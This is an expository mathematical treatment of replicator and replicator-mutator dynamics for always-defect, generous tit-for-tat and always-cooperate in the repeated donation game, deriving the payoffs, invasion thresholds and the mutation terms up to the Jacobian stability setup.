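# Replicator-mutator dynamics of always-defect, generous tit-for-tat and always-cooperate

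## The repeated donation game and the three strategies

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game against one another and tend to adopt the strategies that earn most. One of its oldest subjects is direct reciprocity, in which two individuals who meet repeatedly benefit from cooperating because help given now may be returned later. A small model of direct reciprocity has three types of player: those who always defect, those who always cooperate, and those who play generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and usually returns defection. Players copy strategies that earn well and occasionally switch to a random one. The replicator-mutator equation describes how these two processes change the shares of the three types in a population so large that chance averages out.

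Most of what researchers know about these three strategies comes from finite populations, where chance does not average out. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated a hundred players and found more cooperation when players switched strategies at random at moderate rates than at very low or very high ones. They did not solve the replicator-mutator equation, and their result may not hold for it, although both settings use the same game and the same nine payoffs.

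### The game

In the donation game, each of two players decides whether to help the other without knowing the other's choice. Helping, or cooperating, costs c and gives the other player a benefit b, which is larger than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. In an example from Sigmund's *The Calculus of Selfishness* (2010), each player can pay 5 dollars to give the other 15. If both pay, each gains 10 dollars. But whatever the other player does, a player is 5 dollars better off not paying, so two self-interested players both refuse and gain nothing. The donation game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and a particularly simple one.

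The unit of payoff is arbitrary, so theorists often set b = 1 and let c lie between 0 and 1. Sigmund's dollar amounts then correspond to c = 1/3. Tkadlec and colleagues studied the three strategies in detail at c = 0.7, a much harsher case that will be the running example. In dollars, a player would pay $10.50 to give the partner $15, and mutual cooperation would leave each with only $4.50.

Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, provided they do not know when it ends. If they knew which round was last, both would defect in it because there would be no later rounds to influence. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. One way to avoid this is to roll a die after each round and stop on a six. The standard model instead has infinitely many rounds and scores each player by their average payoff per round.

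### Strategies as points in a square

A strategy for a repeated game can depend on the whole history of play, but a reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move. It consists of the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) also calls these strategies "memory-1/2" because they ignore the player's own move, which is half of the previous round.

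The pairs (p, q) fill the unit square. Always defect (ALLD) is the corner (0, 0), and always cooperate (ALLC) is (1, 1). Plain tit-for-tat (TFT), which copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) lies on the edge between TFT and ALLC, at (1, q) with q strictly between 0 and 1. Its generosity, q, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defects. Sigmund uses the name GTFT only for the most forgiving point on that edge that still gives defectors no advantage, as do Baek and colleagues. Tkadlec and colleagues apply it to the whole edge, which is the sense needed below.

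How often do two reactive players cooperate with each other in the long run? Let the first use S = (p, q) and the second S′ = (p′, q′), and write v and v′ for the fractions of rounds in which each cooperates. The first player meets cooperation a fraction v′ of the time and answers it with probability p; the rest of the time the answer is cooperation with probability q. So

v = p·v′ + q(1 − v′) = q + (p − q)v′,

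and by the same argument v′ = q′ + (p′ − q′)v. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for v gives the cooperation rate of S against S′:

C(S, S′) = [q′(p − q) + q] / [1 − (p − q)(p′ − q′)].

The difference p − q measures how strongly a player responds to the partner. It is 0 for ALLD and ALLC, 1 for TFT and 1 − q for GTFT. Sigmund shows that the effect of the opening moves fades because, every two rounds, the gap between the current and long-run cooperation rates is multiplied by (p − q)(p′ − q′). The gap fails to shrink only when |p − q| = |p′ − q′| = 1, as with two TFT players. For that pair the formula gives 0/0, and Tkadlec and colleagues set the rate at 1/2.

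The payoff follows directly. A player collects a benefit of 1 whenever the partner cooperates and pays c whenever they cooperate themselves:

payoff of S against S′ = C(S′, S) − c·C(S, S′).

The total payoff doesn't depend on whether the two players cooperate in the same rounds, because each player's move adds to it separately.

### The nine payoffs

When GTFT plays ALLD, S = (1, q) and S′ = (0, 0), so the formula gives GTFT a cooperation rate of q and ALLD a rate of 0. The GTFT player therefore loses c in a fraction q of the rounds and gets nothing back, for a payoff of −qc, while the defector earns q. When two GTFT players meet, the numerator is q(1 − q) + q and the denominator is 1 − (1 − q)². Both equal q(2 − q), so the cooperation rate is exactly 1. Even a pair that starts with mutual defection eventually reaches full cooperation, because one player will at some point forgive. The other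 entries are calculated the same way. Each row shows what that strategy earns per round against the strategy at the head of the column.

| | against ALLD | against GTFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | q | 1 |
| GTFT | −qc | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| ALLC | −c | 1 − c | 1 − c |

With c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the values of the running example, the table becomes:

| | against ALLD | against GTFT | against ALLC |
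|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| GTFT | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ALLC | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### Why tit-for-tat became generous

The table shows no benefit from generosity. The parameter q appears only in the payoffs between GTFT and ALLD, where GTFT loses qc and the defector gains q. A player who almost never forgave would do better against ALLD and no worse against the other strategies.

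Forgiveness is useful because players make mistakes, which the table leaves out. Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The partner retaliates in the next round, and the two take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leads both to defect at once. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* reports that, in the long run, the pair earns as little as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins. Making accidents rarer does not help, since it lengthens the good spells and the bad spells alike. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance drops sharply at arbitrarily low levels of noise. He also found that some unconditional generosity remedies this, and showed that a player can be generous to a degree without inviting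 exploitation.

When two GTFT players meet, each defection provokes another with probability 1 − q, so one accidental defection leads to an average of (1 − q)/q more before cooperation resumes. That average is 9 for q = 0.1 and about 2.3 for q = 0.3.

Nowak and Sigmund found the same strategy in 1992 by a different method. They picked strategies at random from the square and let those with higher payoffs replace those with lower payoffs. In Sigmund's account of the simulation, a strategy close to ALLD took over first, one close to TFT then often displaced it, and GTFT displaced that in turn. He adds that GTFT cannot beat ALLD on its own and needs TFT to displace ALLD first. The trio of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC contains no TFT, so a population of these three would need something else to escape defection.

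The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* repeat the exercise with 225 strategies spread evenly over the square. In the last phase, increasingly generous versions of GTFT replace one another until the process stops at a particular value of q.

That value is easy to find for the donation game. Consider a player who faces GTFT and thinks about defecting once. Defecting saves c now. It also forfeits the partner's help in the next round with probability 1 − q, and that help is worth 1. So defection is a bad bargain as long as c is less than 1 − q, or

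q < 1 − c.

The table gives the same condition, because against GTFT a defector earns q and another GTFT player earns 1 − c. In the running example, the upper limit on generosity is 0.3, and the chosen value of 0.1 is well below it.

Testing GTFT against ALLD is enough to rule out gains from occasional defection too. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) explain why in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. In any game where the two players' moves contribute separately to the payoffs, at least one of the best replies to a reactive strategy is to play the same action in every round. In the donation game, the only such strategies are ALLD and ALLC, and ALLC earns as much against GTFT as GTFT earns against itself. GTFT is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to switch, whenever q is at most 1 − c.

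Exactly at the ceiling, every strategy earns the same against GTFT. Sigmund, like Baek and colleagues, uses the name GTFT only for this case. Above the ceiling, a defector earns more than a GTFT player against both GTFT and ALLD.

### How the strategies fare in pairs

When q is below 1 − c, a player surrounded by ALLD players or by GTFT players earns more by using the same strategy as they do. Among defectors, a defector gets 0 a round and a GTFT player gets −0.07. Among GTFT players, a GTFT player gets 0.3 and a defector gets 0.1. A lone GTFT player therefore trails the defectors around it by only 0.07, while a lone defector trails the GTFT players by 0.2. The first gap is small because GTFT refuses to help defectors nine times out of ten.

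ALLC has no such protection. In any mix of the two strategies, ALLD earns 0.7 more than ALLC. Against ALLD, a defector gets 0 and a cooperator gets −0.7, while against ALLC they get 1 and 0.3. The payoff of 1 that ALLD earns against ALLC is by far the largest in the table.

GTFT and ALLC do equally well when defectors are absent. All four payoff entries for the pair are 0.3, everybody cooperates in every round, and an observer could not tell the two types apart by watching them play. Against a defector, a GTFT player loses 0.07 per round on average and an ALLC player loses 0.7, so GTFT comes out ahead by 0.63. The neutrality between GTFT and ALLC is dangerous because selection does not keep a population at GTFT when there are no defectors to retaliate against.

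Tkadlec and colleagues reject the view that this game is like rock-paper-scissors, with ALLD beating ALLC and GTFT beating ALLD. The table supports them, because only one pair of strategies has a winner, whereas every pair does in rock-paper-scissors.

### Selection and mutation

To describe how a population changes, the model needs both the payoffs and a two-part rule by which players revise their strategies.

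In the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues, selection works by imitation. A player compares their own average payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, and the better the role model has done, the more likely the player is to switch to the role model's strategy. The selection intensity β sets how strongly payoff differences affect this choice, and at β = 0 they have no effect. The running example uses a population of N = 100 and β = 10, which Tkadlec and colleagues consider intermediate. A biologist can read the same step as reproduction, with successful types leaving more offspring.

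Mutation means adopting a strategy at random, regardless of payoff. Under uniform mutation, each of the three strategies is chosen with probability 1/3, including the player's current one, so a third of mutations change nothing. In a finite population, u is the probability that a revision is a mutation rather than copying. The deterministic equation has a separate mutation rate, μ.

Mutation need not be as rare as a copying error in a gene when it represents people trying out strategies. Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments with human subjects in which the estimated rate of random exploration was far too high for a modeller to treat mutation as negligible. Mutation also need not be uniform. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, keeps the same two-part rule but biases mutation towards strategies whose probabilities are close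 to 0 or 1, in populations of up to 100,000.

### Why these three

When Tkadlec and colleagues let simulated players choose from the whole square of reactive strategies, the population spent most of its time in two regions. One contains strategies that never forgive a defection and seldom or only sometimes return cooperation, with ALLD at its corner. The other contains GTFT strategies with generosity up to 1 − c. An obvious simplification is to keep only one strategy from each region, ALLD and GTFT.

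The model needs a third strategy. In the full square, as the mutation rate falls from its maximum, cooperation first declines, then rises steeply, then declines again. Tkadlec and colleagues found neither the dip nor the rise with ALLD and GTFT alone, because those two strategies leave out the neutrality along the edge p = 1. Apart from the special case of TFT, all strategies on that edge cooperate fully with one another, so a population can drift along it towards more forgiveness, past the ceiling, to where defectors can profit.

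Including ALLC restores this drift to the model, because the population can now move from GTFT toward unconditional cooperation. If GTFT were dropped instead, only ALLD and ALLC would remain, and defectors would win because neither strategy retaliates. The model therefore needs at least three strategies to include both retaliation and the drift away from it.

A drift from GTFT to ALLC has the same average effect on a defector as a gradual increase in GTFT's generosity, q. If a share z of the population plays ALLC and the rest play GTFT, a defector who meets them at random receives help with an average probability of q + (1 − q)z, just as it would in a uniform GTFT population with that higher generosity. With q = 0.1, for instance, one ALLC player in ten raises the effective generosity to 0.19.

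## Population compositions as points in a triangle, and selection without mutation

The composition of the population is the list (x, y, z) of the shares of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. The shares add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. If 50 players in a hundred are ALLD and 30 are GTFT, the other 20 must be ALLC. The set of all compositions is called a simplex. For three strategies it is a triangle, and each composition corresponds to one point of it.

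### Reading the triangle

Each population composition is a point in an equilateral triangle with ALLD at the bottom left, ALLC at the bottom right and GTFT at the top. A strategy's share is the point's distance from the side opposite that strategy's corner, divided by the triangle's height. The shares add up to 1 because the distances from any point in an equilateral triangle to its three sides add up to the height.

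At a corner, everybody uses the same strategy. Along a side, one strategy is missing: GTFT on the base, ALLC on the left side and ALLD on the right side. All three are present in the interior, and each makes up a third of the population at the centre.

The population of 50 ALLD, 30 GTFT and 20 ALLC players, or (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), is plotted where two lines cross. One is horizontal, three tenths of the way from the base to the GTFT corner. The other is parallel to the right side, halfway between that side and the ALLD corner. The share of ALLC needs no third line, because the crossing point is already two tenths of the way from the left side to the ALLC corner. For plotting by computer, the corners can be placed at (0, 0) for ALLD, (1, 0) for ALLC and (0.5, 0.866) for GTFT. If y is the share of GTFT and z the share of ALLC, the point is then z + y/2 = 0.35 across and 0.866y = 0.26 up.

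Two kinds of line are useful later. Along a horizontal line, the share of GTFT is constant and only the shares of ALLD and ALLC change. Along a straight line from the ALLD corner, the share of ALLD changes but the ratio of GTFT to ALLC is constant.

A population of 100 players has only 5,151 possible compositions, which form a fine grid of points in the triangle. In an infinitely large population, every point is possible.

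### The cooperation rate at a point

A GTFT player cooperates at the rate q with defectors, who are a share x of its partners, and fully with everyone else. In total it therefore cooperates in a fraction 1 − (1 − q)x of its moves. Weighting each strategy by its share gives

cooperation rate = y[1 − (1 − q)x] + z = 1 − x − (1 − q)xy.

The term x is the cooperation that defectors withhold, and (1 − q)xy is what GTFT players withhold from defectors. At the centre, with q = 0.1, the cooperation rate is 1 − 1/3 − 0.9/9 = 5.1/9, or about 0.57. Tkadlec and colleagues obtain the same number for a population in which every revision is a mutation (u = 1) by averaging the nine pairwise cooperation rates, of which five are 1, one is 0.1 and the three for ALLD are 0.

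The cooperation rate is 1 everywhere on the right side, whatever the mix of GTFT and ALLC. On the other two sides, the same share of defectors can result in quite different rates. If half the population is ALLD, the rate is 0.5 when the other half is ALLC and only 0.275 when it is GTFT. Retaliation protects GTFT players, but it also makes the population less cooperative while defectors are present.

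Each cooperative move produces a benefit of 1 at a cost of c, so the average payoff is 1 − c times the cooperation rate. At the centre of the triangle in the running example, it is 0.3 × 0.567 = 0.17.

### Arrows and heat maps

Researchers draw two kinds of picture on this triangle. One uses arrows to show the direction in which the composition changes from each point. Following the arrows from a starting point traces a trajectory, the path that the population takes. Arrows suit a deterministic equation, in which the present composition determines all later ones.

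The other is a heat map, which colours each composition according to how often a population has it over a long period. It suits a finite population, where chance changes the composition and no single path shows the full range of behaviour. Tkadlec and colleagues drew eight such maps of their simulated population of 100, for mutation rates u from 1 down to about 0.0016, with red for the compositions that occurred most often.

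A heat map doesn't show which way the population moves, and a red patch need not be a place where selection causes no change. At u = 1, each player picks a strategy at random, so the simulated population stays close to the centre, and the share of each strategy typically differs from a third by only about 5 percentage points. But payoffs at the centre are far from equal: ALLD earns 0.37, GTFT 0.18 and ALLC −0.03. If the players started to copy more successful strategies, the population would immediately leave the centre.

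### The replicator equation

Now take an infinitely large population without mutation. From time to time a player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other player and switches to that player's strategy if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Write f_D, f_G and f_C for the average payoffs of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC, and f̄ for the population average. Comparisons between ALLD and GTFT players happen at a rate proportional to xy, so ALLD gains xy(f_D − f_G) from GTFT, where a negative gain is a loss. Likewise it gains xz(f_D − f_C) from ALLC. Adding the two gives the growth of ALLD, and the same reasoning applies to the other strategies:

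dx/dt = x(f_D − f̄),
dy/dt = y(f_G − f̄),
dz/dt = z(f_C − f̄).

This is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys it alongside other deterministic models of how strategies spread.

The payoffs come from the table of nine entries, with each entry weighted by the share of the partner it refers to:

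f_D = qy + z,
f_G = −qcx + (1 − c)(y + z),
f_C = −cx + (1 − c)(y + z).

At the composition plotted above, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), ALLD earns 0.23, GTFT earns 0.115 and ALLC earns −0.2, and the population average is 0.1095. ALLD's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.060, GTFT's share grows at 0.002 and ALLC's share shrinks at 0.062. The arrow at this point runs almost horizontally to the left because defectors are replacing unconditional cooperators.

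If a strategy's share is zero, it stays at zero, because its rate of change contains the share itself as a factor. Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. A population on a side of the triangle therefore never leaves that side, so each side can be treated as a separate contest between two strategies.

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, worked out this flow for a game between ALLD, ALLC and plain TFT players that ends after each round with a fixed probability q, and so lasts 1/q rounds on average. TFT helps a defector only in the first round, so a defector receives help in a fraction q of the rounds, just as it does from a GTFT player in an endless game. The nine average payoffs per round are therefore the same as those used here. As long as nobody makes mistakes, everything Brandt and Sigmund prove about TFT under the replicator equation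 is also true of GTFT.

### The three sides

On the base, where there is no GTFT, ALLD earns c more than ALLC whatever the mix, so any nonzero share of defectors grows until it makes up the whole population.

On the left side, between ALLD and GTFT, the winner depends on the starting point. GTFT players trail defectors by qc in meetings with ALLD and lead them by 1 − c − q in meetings with GTFT. The two strategies earn the same when

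qc(1 − y) = (1 − c − q)y, which gives y* = qc / [(1 − c)(1 − q)].

In the running example, the invasion barrier y* satisfies 0.07(1 − y*) = 0.2y*, so y* = 0.07/0.27, or about 0.26. With more than 26 per cent GTFT the population goes to all GTFT, and with less it goes to all ALLD, so the contest is called bistable. Exactly at the barrier nothing changes, but any small deviation grows.

GTFT and ALLC earn the same on the right side of the triangle, called the neutral edge, so every point there is a rest point, meaning a composition that does not change.

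The points of the neutral edge differ only in what happens when a few defectors appear. Among GTFT and ALLC players a defector earns qy + z, and the residents earn 1 − c. With y = 1 − z, the defector earns more when

z > z* = (1 − c − q) / (1 − q).

This value, the tolerance threshold, is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, in the running example, so a population of GTFT players can include 22 per cent unconditional cooperators before defectors can invade. The effective generosity q + (1 − q)z, which is the average chance that a defector receives help in such a mix, gives the same threshold because it reaches the ceiling of 1 − c at z*. The points with z up to z* are Nash equilibria, and the others are not.

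### What happens when all three are present

Only meetings with defectors set GTFT and ALLC apart. An ALLC player loses c in each of these and a GTFT player loses qc, which means that

f_G − f_C = c(1 − q)x.

In the running example the gap is 0.63x. It is positive whenever there are any defectors at all, and this has two consequences.

All three strategies would have to earn the same payoff at a rest point in the interior. GTFT always earns more than ALLC in the interior, so no such point exists and the three strategies cannot settle into a permanent mixture under this equation.

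The ratio of GTFT to ALLC, y/z, also always rises. Under the replicator equation, its relative growth rate equals the payoff gap between the two strategies, c(1 − q)x. Every trajectory in the interior of the triangle therefore keeps moving upwards across the straight lines from the ALLD corner. The ratio can rise even while both shares are falling, provided that ALLC falls proportionally faster.

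Whether the share of GTFT itself rises is a separate question, since GTFT may beat ALLC and still earn less than average. Its advantage over the average consists of its lead over each of the other two strategies, weighted by their shares:

f_G − f̄ = x(f_G − f_D) + z(f_G − f_C).

The lead over ALLD is −qcx + (1 − c − q)y − cz, and the lead over ALLC is c(1 − q)x. Putting these in and collecting terms leaves

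f_G − f̄ = x[(1 − c − q)y − qc(x + z)] = (1 − c)(1 − q)x(y − y*).

GTFT's share grows when it is above y* and shrinks when it is below, as on the left side of the triangle. The invasion barrier is therefore a horizontal line across the whole triangle.

In the formula, x and z appear in the bracket only as a sum, so an ALLC player has the same effect as a defector on whether GTFT spreads. ALLC players help GTFT players and defectors equally, but defectors give nothing in return. GTFT's lead over ALLC offsets most of what it loses to defectors in this way, leaving a loss of qc, the same as from meeting a defector.

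### Where trajectories end

If a population starts below the horizontal line, GTFT declines and the population ends at the ALLD corner. If it starts above the line, GTFT grows until no defectors remain, and the population stops on the neutral edge at a point with at most 22 per cent ALLC. A population that starts exactly on the line moves left along it, losing ALLC players, and stops at the barrier on the left side.

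The number of defectors at the start therefore does not decide who wins. In a population with 20 per cent ALLD, 20 per cent GTFT and 60 per cent ALLC, defectors take over because GTFT is below the barrier, even though four players in five are cooperators. A population with 70 per cent ALLD and 30 per cent GTFT ends in full cooperation.

The strategy that earns the most at the start does not always win. At the centre of the triangle, ALLD earns twice as much as GTFT, yet a trajectory from there leads to the neutral edge because GTFT's share of the population, one third, is above the 26 per cent threshold.

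Brandt and Sigmund found a combination of the shares that stays constant along each trajectory, which makes it possible to calculate such outcomes without following the path step by step. Above the line, in the notation used here, it is equivalent to

z^q (y − y*)^(1 − q) / y.

When the population starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), ALLD first grows from half the population to about two thirds by exploiting ALLC players. By then GTFT has risen slightly to 32 per cent, and almost no ALLC players are left. With hardly anyone to exploit, ALLD then falls to zero, and the population ends as almost pure GTFT. If GTFT and ALLC had each started at 25 per cent, ALLD would have won from the same initial share.

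The same formula shows what happens when a few defectors enter a fully cooperative population. In the running example, the outcome depends on the share of ALLC. If ALLC makes up less than 22 per cent of the population, the defectors earn less than everyone else and die out. If ALLC makes up more than 74 per cent, GTFT is below the barrier and the defectors take over. Between those values, the defectors spread at first and then die out, which Brandt and Sigmund call "a kind of Pyrrhic victory".

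Suppose the residents are half GTFT and half ALLC. The defectors rise to about 27 per cent of the population, by which time ALLC has dropped to about 11 per cent. When the defectors have disappeared, GTFT makes up 98 per cent of the population and ALLC 2 per cent. The invasion has raised the ratio of GTFT to ALLC from 1 to about 45, and the population is now well protected against the next invasion.

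So defectors can invade, meaning they increase when rare, once the fraction of ALLC exceeds z*. They need a much larger fraction, above 1 − y*, to win outright. This second threshold is higher than z* whenever q is below its ceiling of 1 − c.

The share of the triangle that leads to cooperation depends on both the cost and the generosity. The region above the line is a smaller triangle of the same shape, with sides 1 − y* times as long, so it covers (1 − y*)² of the total area.

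| Cost c | Generosity q | Invasion barrier y* | Tolerance threshold z* | Part of the triangle that leads to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 91% |

As generosity q increases, GTFT needs a larger share of the population to displace defectors, and a smaller share of ALLC players is enough to let defectors return. At q = 0.3, the maximum when c = 0.7, the share GTFT needs reaches 1 and the ALLC share that lets defectors return falls to 0.

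These percentages apply to the replicator equation, not to the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues. Their players follow a different imitation rule, under which doubling the payoff gap does not double the chance of switching. The two thresholds are the same under both rules, because they mark where two strategies earn the same payoff, but the straight line across the interior is specific to the replicator equation. In the simulations, chance can also move a population across any of these boundaries.

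### Why this is not a rock-paper-scissors cycle

In a triangle diagram of rock-paper-scissors, the arrows on the three sides all point the same way around the triangle. In the simplest version of the game, the population circles forever around a rest point in the middle.

Here only the base has an arrow from one corner to the other. The arrows on the left side point away from the barrier in both directions, and the right side has no arrows. There is no rest point in the middle to circle around. Even without that fact, the population could not circle, because the ratio of GTFT to ALLC can only rise while defectors are present and would have to fall for the population to return to an earlier composition.

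Tkadlec and colleagues describe a cycle around the triangle, from ALLD to GTFT, on towards ALLC and back to ALLD. Selection accounts for only part of it. Selection moves a population from the barrier to GTFT, and from a mix rich in ALLC to ALLD. It cannot raise GTFT from a few players to 26 per cent when most players are defectors, and it does not move a population along the neutral edge. Something else must drive those two steps, such as random drift in a finite population.

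### The fragility of the neutral edge

On the neutral edge, GTFT and ALLC have exactly equal payoffs, so selection does not reverse a shift from GTFT to ALLC, and even a tiny change to the payoffs can make populations all along the edge start to move. At an ordinary stable rest point, by contrast, selection pushes the population back after a disturbance, and a slight change to the payoffs moves the rest point only slightly and leaves the flow around it much as before.

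GTFT players, unlike ALLC players, have to keep track of what their partner did. Suppose this costs them v per round. GTFT then earns more than ALLC only if c(1 − q)x is larger than v. For v = 0.01 in the running example, that means more than 1.6 per cent defectors. With fewer defectors, ALLC earns more, and the population moves along the edge towards ALLC until it can no longer resist an invasion.

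Brandt and Sigmund discuss this variant, which comes from work by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak. It has a rest point in the interior, which for v = 0.01 lies at 1.6 per cent ALLD, 78 per cent GTFT and 21 per cent ALLC. Trajectories spiral away from this unstable point, and nearly all trajectories in the interior end with a population of only defectors. Without the cost, 55 per cent of the triangle led to cooperation, but any cost above zero reduces that share to almost zero.

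If an intended act of help sometimes fails, reciprocators and unconditional cooperators no longer do equally well against each other. Brandt and Sigmund show that, in their game of uncertain length, a single stable mixture of TFT and ALLC then replaces the line of rest points on the TFT–ALLC edge. Populations above a horizontal line in the triangle circle endlessly around a rest point containing all three strategies, while defectors still take over in populations below it.

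Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, found a similar rest point for plain TFT in the endlessly repeated game. With c = 0.7 and an error in 1 per cent of moves, their formula gives a rest point of about 14 per cent ALLD, 14 per cent ALLC and 71 per cent TFT. Without mutation, nearby populations circle this point without converging on it or escaping.

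The flow derived here, with its straight dividing line and its edge of rest points, is therefore correct only if players make no errors, all strategies take equal effort to use, and nobody switches strategy at random. Mutation also disturbs the neutral edge because it keeps introducing defectors, and GTFT and ALLC earn different payoffs whenever defectors are present.

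## The replicator-mutator equation

Under the replicator equation every copy of a strategy is perfect, so a strategy that nobody uses never appears. The usual way to include mutation is to let some copies turn out differently from the original. Write x_1, x_2 and x_3 for the shares of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC, and let Q_ji be the probability that a copy of strategy j turns out to be strategy i. The replicator-mutator equation is

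dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ji − f̄x_i,

where f̄ = Σ_j x_j f_j is the average payoff, as before. Most authors write φ for it.

The equation treats payoffs as rates of copying. Players of type j produce copies at the rate x_j f_j, and a fraction Q_ji of those copies are of type i. Summing over j gives the rate at which new players of type i appear. Every copy is one of the three types, so each row of the matrix Q adds up to 1, and new players of all types appear at a total rate of f̄. Subtracting f̄x_i from the equation for each type i removes players at the same total rate, which keeps the shares adding up to 1.

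In biology, Q_ji is the probability that a parent of type j has offspring of type i. Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, also interpret it culturally, as the probability that someone trying to learn the behaviour of a type j player ends up with behaviour i. They show that, in discrete time, the rule is the same as one round of selection followed by one round of mutation.

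Two older equations are special cases. If copying is perfect, Q has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum reduces to x_i f_i and the equation becomes the replicator equation. If instead the payoffs are constant, regardless of who else is in the population, it becomes the quasispecies equation, which describes molecules such as RNA that copy themselves with errors. Komarova (2004), in *Replicator–mutator equation, universality property and population dynamics of learning*, lists both cases. She adds that Page and Nowak showed in 2002 that the replicator-mutator equation is equivalent to a generalised Price equation. The Price equation, from evolutionary genetics, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission.

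### Mutation as a separate term

Population geneticists had been using a second form for overlapping generations, in which selection and mutation act side by side. With uniform mutation among three strategies it is

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄) + μ(1/3 − x_i).

Players now give up their strategy at the rate μ, whatever they earn, and pick one of the three at random. Strategy i loses μx_i players in this way and gains μ/3. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, use the same rule with n strategies instead of three.

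*Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2023) calls mutation "multiplicative" when it acts through the matrix Q and "additive" when it enters the equation as a separate term. Multiplicative mutation suits models of offspring that differ from their parents, while additive mutation suits models of adults who change their behaviour. A single equation can include both, as in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025). The additive form is also called the Crow-Kimura equation.

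The two forms respond differently to a change that ought not to matter. Suppose a copy mutates with probability m and then becomes each of the three strategies with probability 1/3. The multiplicative form becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄) + m(f̄/3 − x_i f_i).

Adding a constant K to all nine payoffs leaves the difference f_i − f̄ and therefore selection unchanged, but the mutation term changes by mK(1/3 − x_i). A positive K makes the population mutate more, even though receiving the same extra payoff in every round, whatever anybody does, gives players no new reason to prefer one strategy to another.

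With this game's payoffs, defectors who meet only defectors earn 0, so they make no copies and hence no mutants. A population of pure defectors would therefore never change, however large m is. If 1 were added to every payoff, GTFT mutants would appear in that population at the rate m/3, and if 10 were added, at ten times that rate. Negative payoffs are a worse problem, because an ALLC player among defectors earns −0.7 and would produce a negative number of copies. If the only possible mutation were from ALLC to GTFT, the share of GTFT would fall below zero in a population of 90 per cent ALLD and 10 per cent ALLC.

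Researchers who use the multiplicative form avoid this by choosing payoffs that are never negative. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use single-round payoffs from 0 to 5. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, set the copying rate to 1 − w + w × payoff, so when w is small, the game has little effect on a player's success. Both choices are reasonable, but a mutation rate from such a model can be interpreted only alongside the model's baseline.

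The additive form needs no baseline, because payoffs enter it only as differences. Hofbauer (1985), in *The Selection Mutation Equation*, derived it from the multiplicative form. In the notation above, if K grows and m shrinks so that mK stays equal to μ, the term m(f̄/3 − x_i f_i) vanishes and μ(1/3 − x_i) remains. The two forms are therefore essentially equivalent when the game makes only small differences to success and mutation is rare. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, take the same limit for several interacting populations to get an equation unaffected by a constant background payoff.

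The rest of the analysis uses the additive form. It is also closer to the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues, in which a player's chance of exploring does not depend on how well the player is doing. However, their u is a probability, whereas μ is a rate. Doubling μ and all the payoffs only doubles the speed of the dynamics, so the size of μ matters only relative to the benefit of 1.

### From three equations to two

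What follows is a calculation from the table of nine payoffs. Because the shares add up to 1, it is enough to follow y and z and to read x as an abbreviation for 1 − y − z. The lead of GTFT over the average, derived earlier, is x[(1 − c)(1 − q)y − qc]. ALLC earns c(1 − q)x less than GTFT, so its lead is x[(1 − c)(1 − q)y − c]. Putting both into the additive form gives

dy/dt = xy[(1 − c)(1 − q)y − qc] + μ(1/3 − y),
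dz/dt = xz[(1 − c)(1 − q)y − c] + μ(1/3 − z).

In the running example these are

dy/dt = xy(0.27y − 0.07) + μ(1/3 − y),
dz/dt = xz(0.27y − 0.7) + μ(1/3 − z).

For any positive μ, the sides of the triangle have no rest points. A strategy with a share of zero gains μ/3 and loses nothing, so the arrows on every side point inwards. All rest points therefore lie in the interior, where the replicator equation had none.

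### The Jacobian matrix

To find out whether a rest point is stable, move the population slightly away from it and see whether the displacement grows. For small displacements the two equations are nearly linear, and their four slopes form the Jacobian matrix:

| | slope with respect to y | slope with respect to z |
|---|---|---|
| of dy/dt | J₁₁ | J₁₂ |
| of dz/dt | J₂₁ | J₂₂ |

Two numbers summarise it, the trace T = J₁₁ + J₂₂ and the determinant D = J₁₁J₂₂ − J₁₂J₂₁. Displacements grow or shrink like e^(λt), where the two possible values of λ, the eigenvalues, solve

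λ² − Tλ + D = 0.

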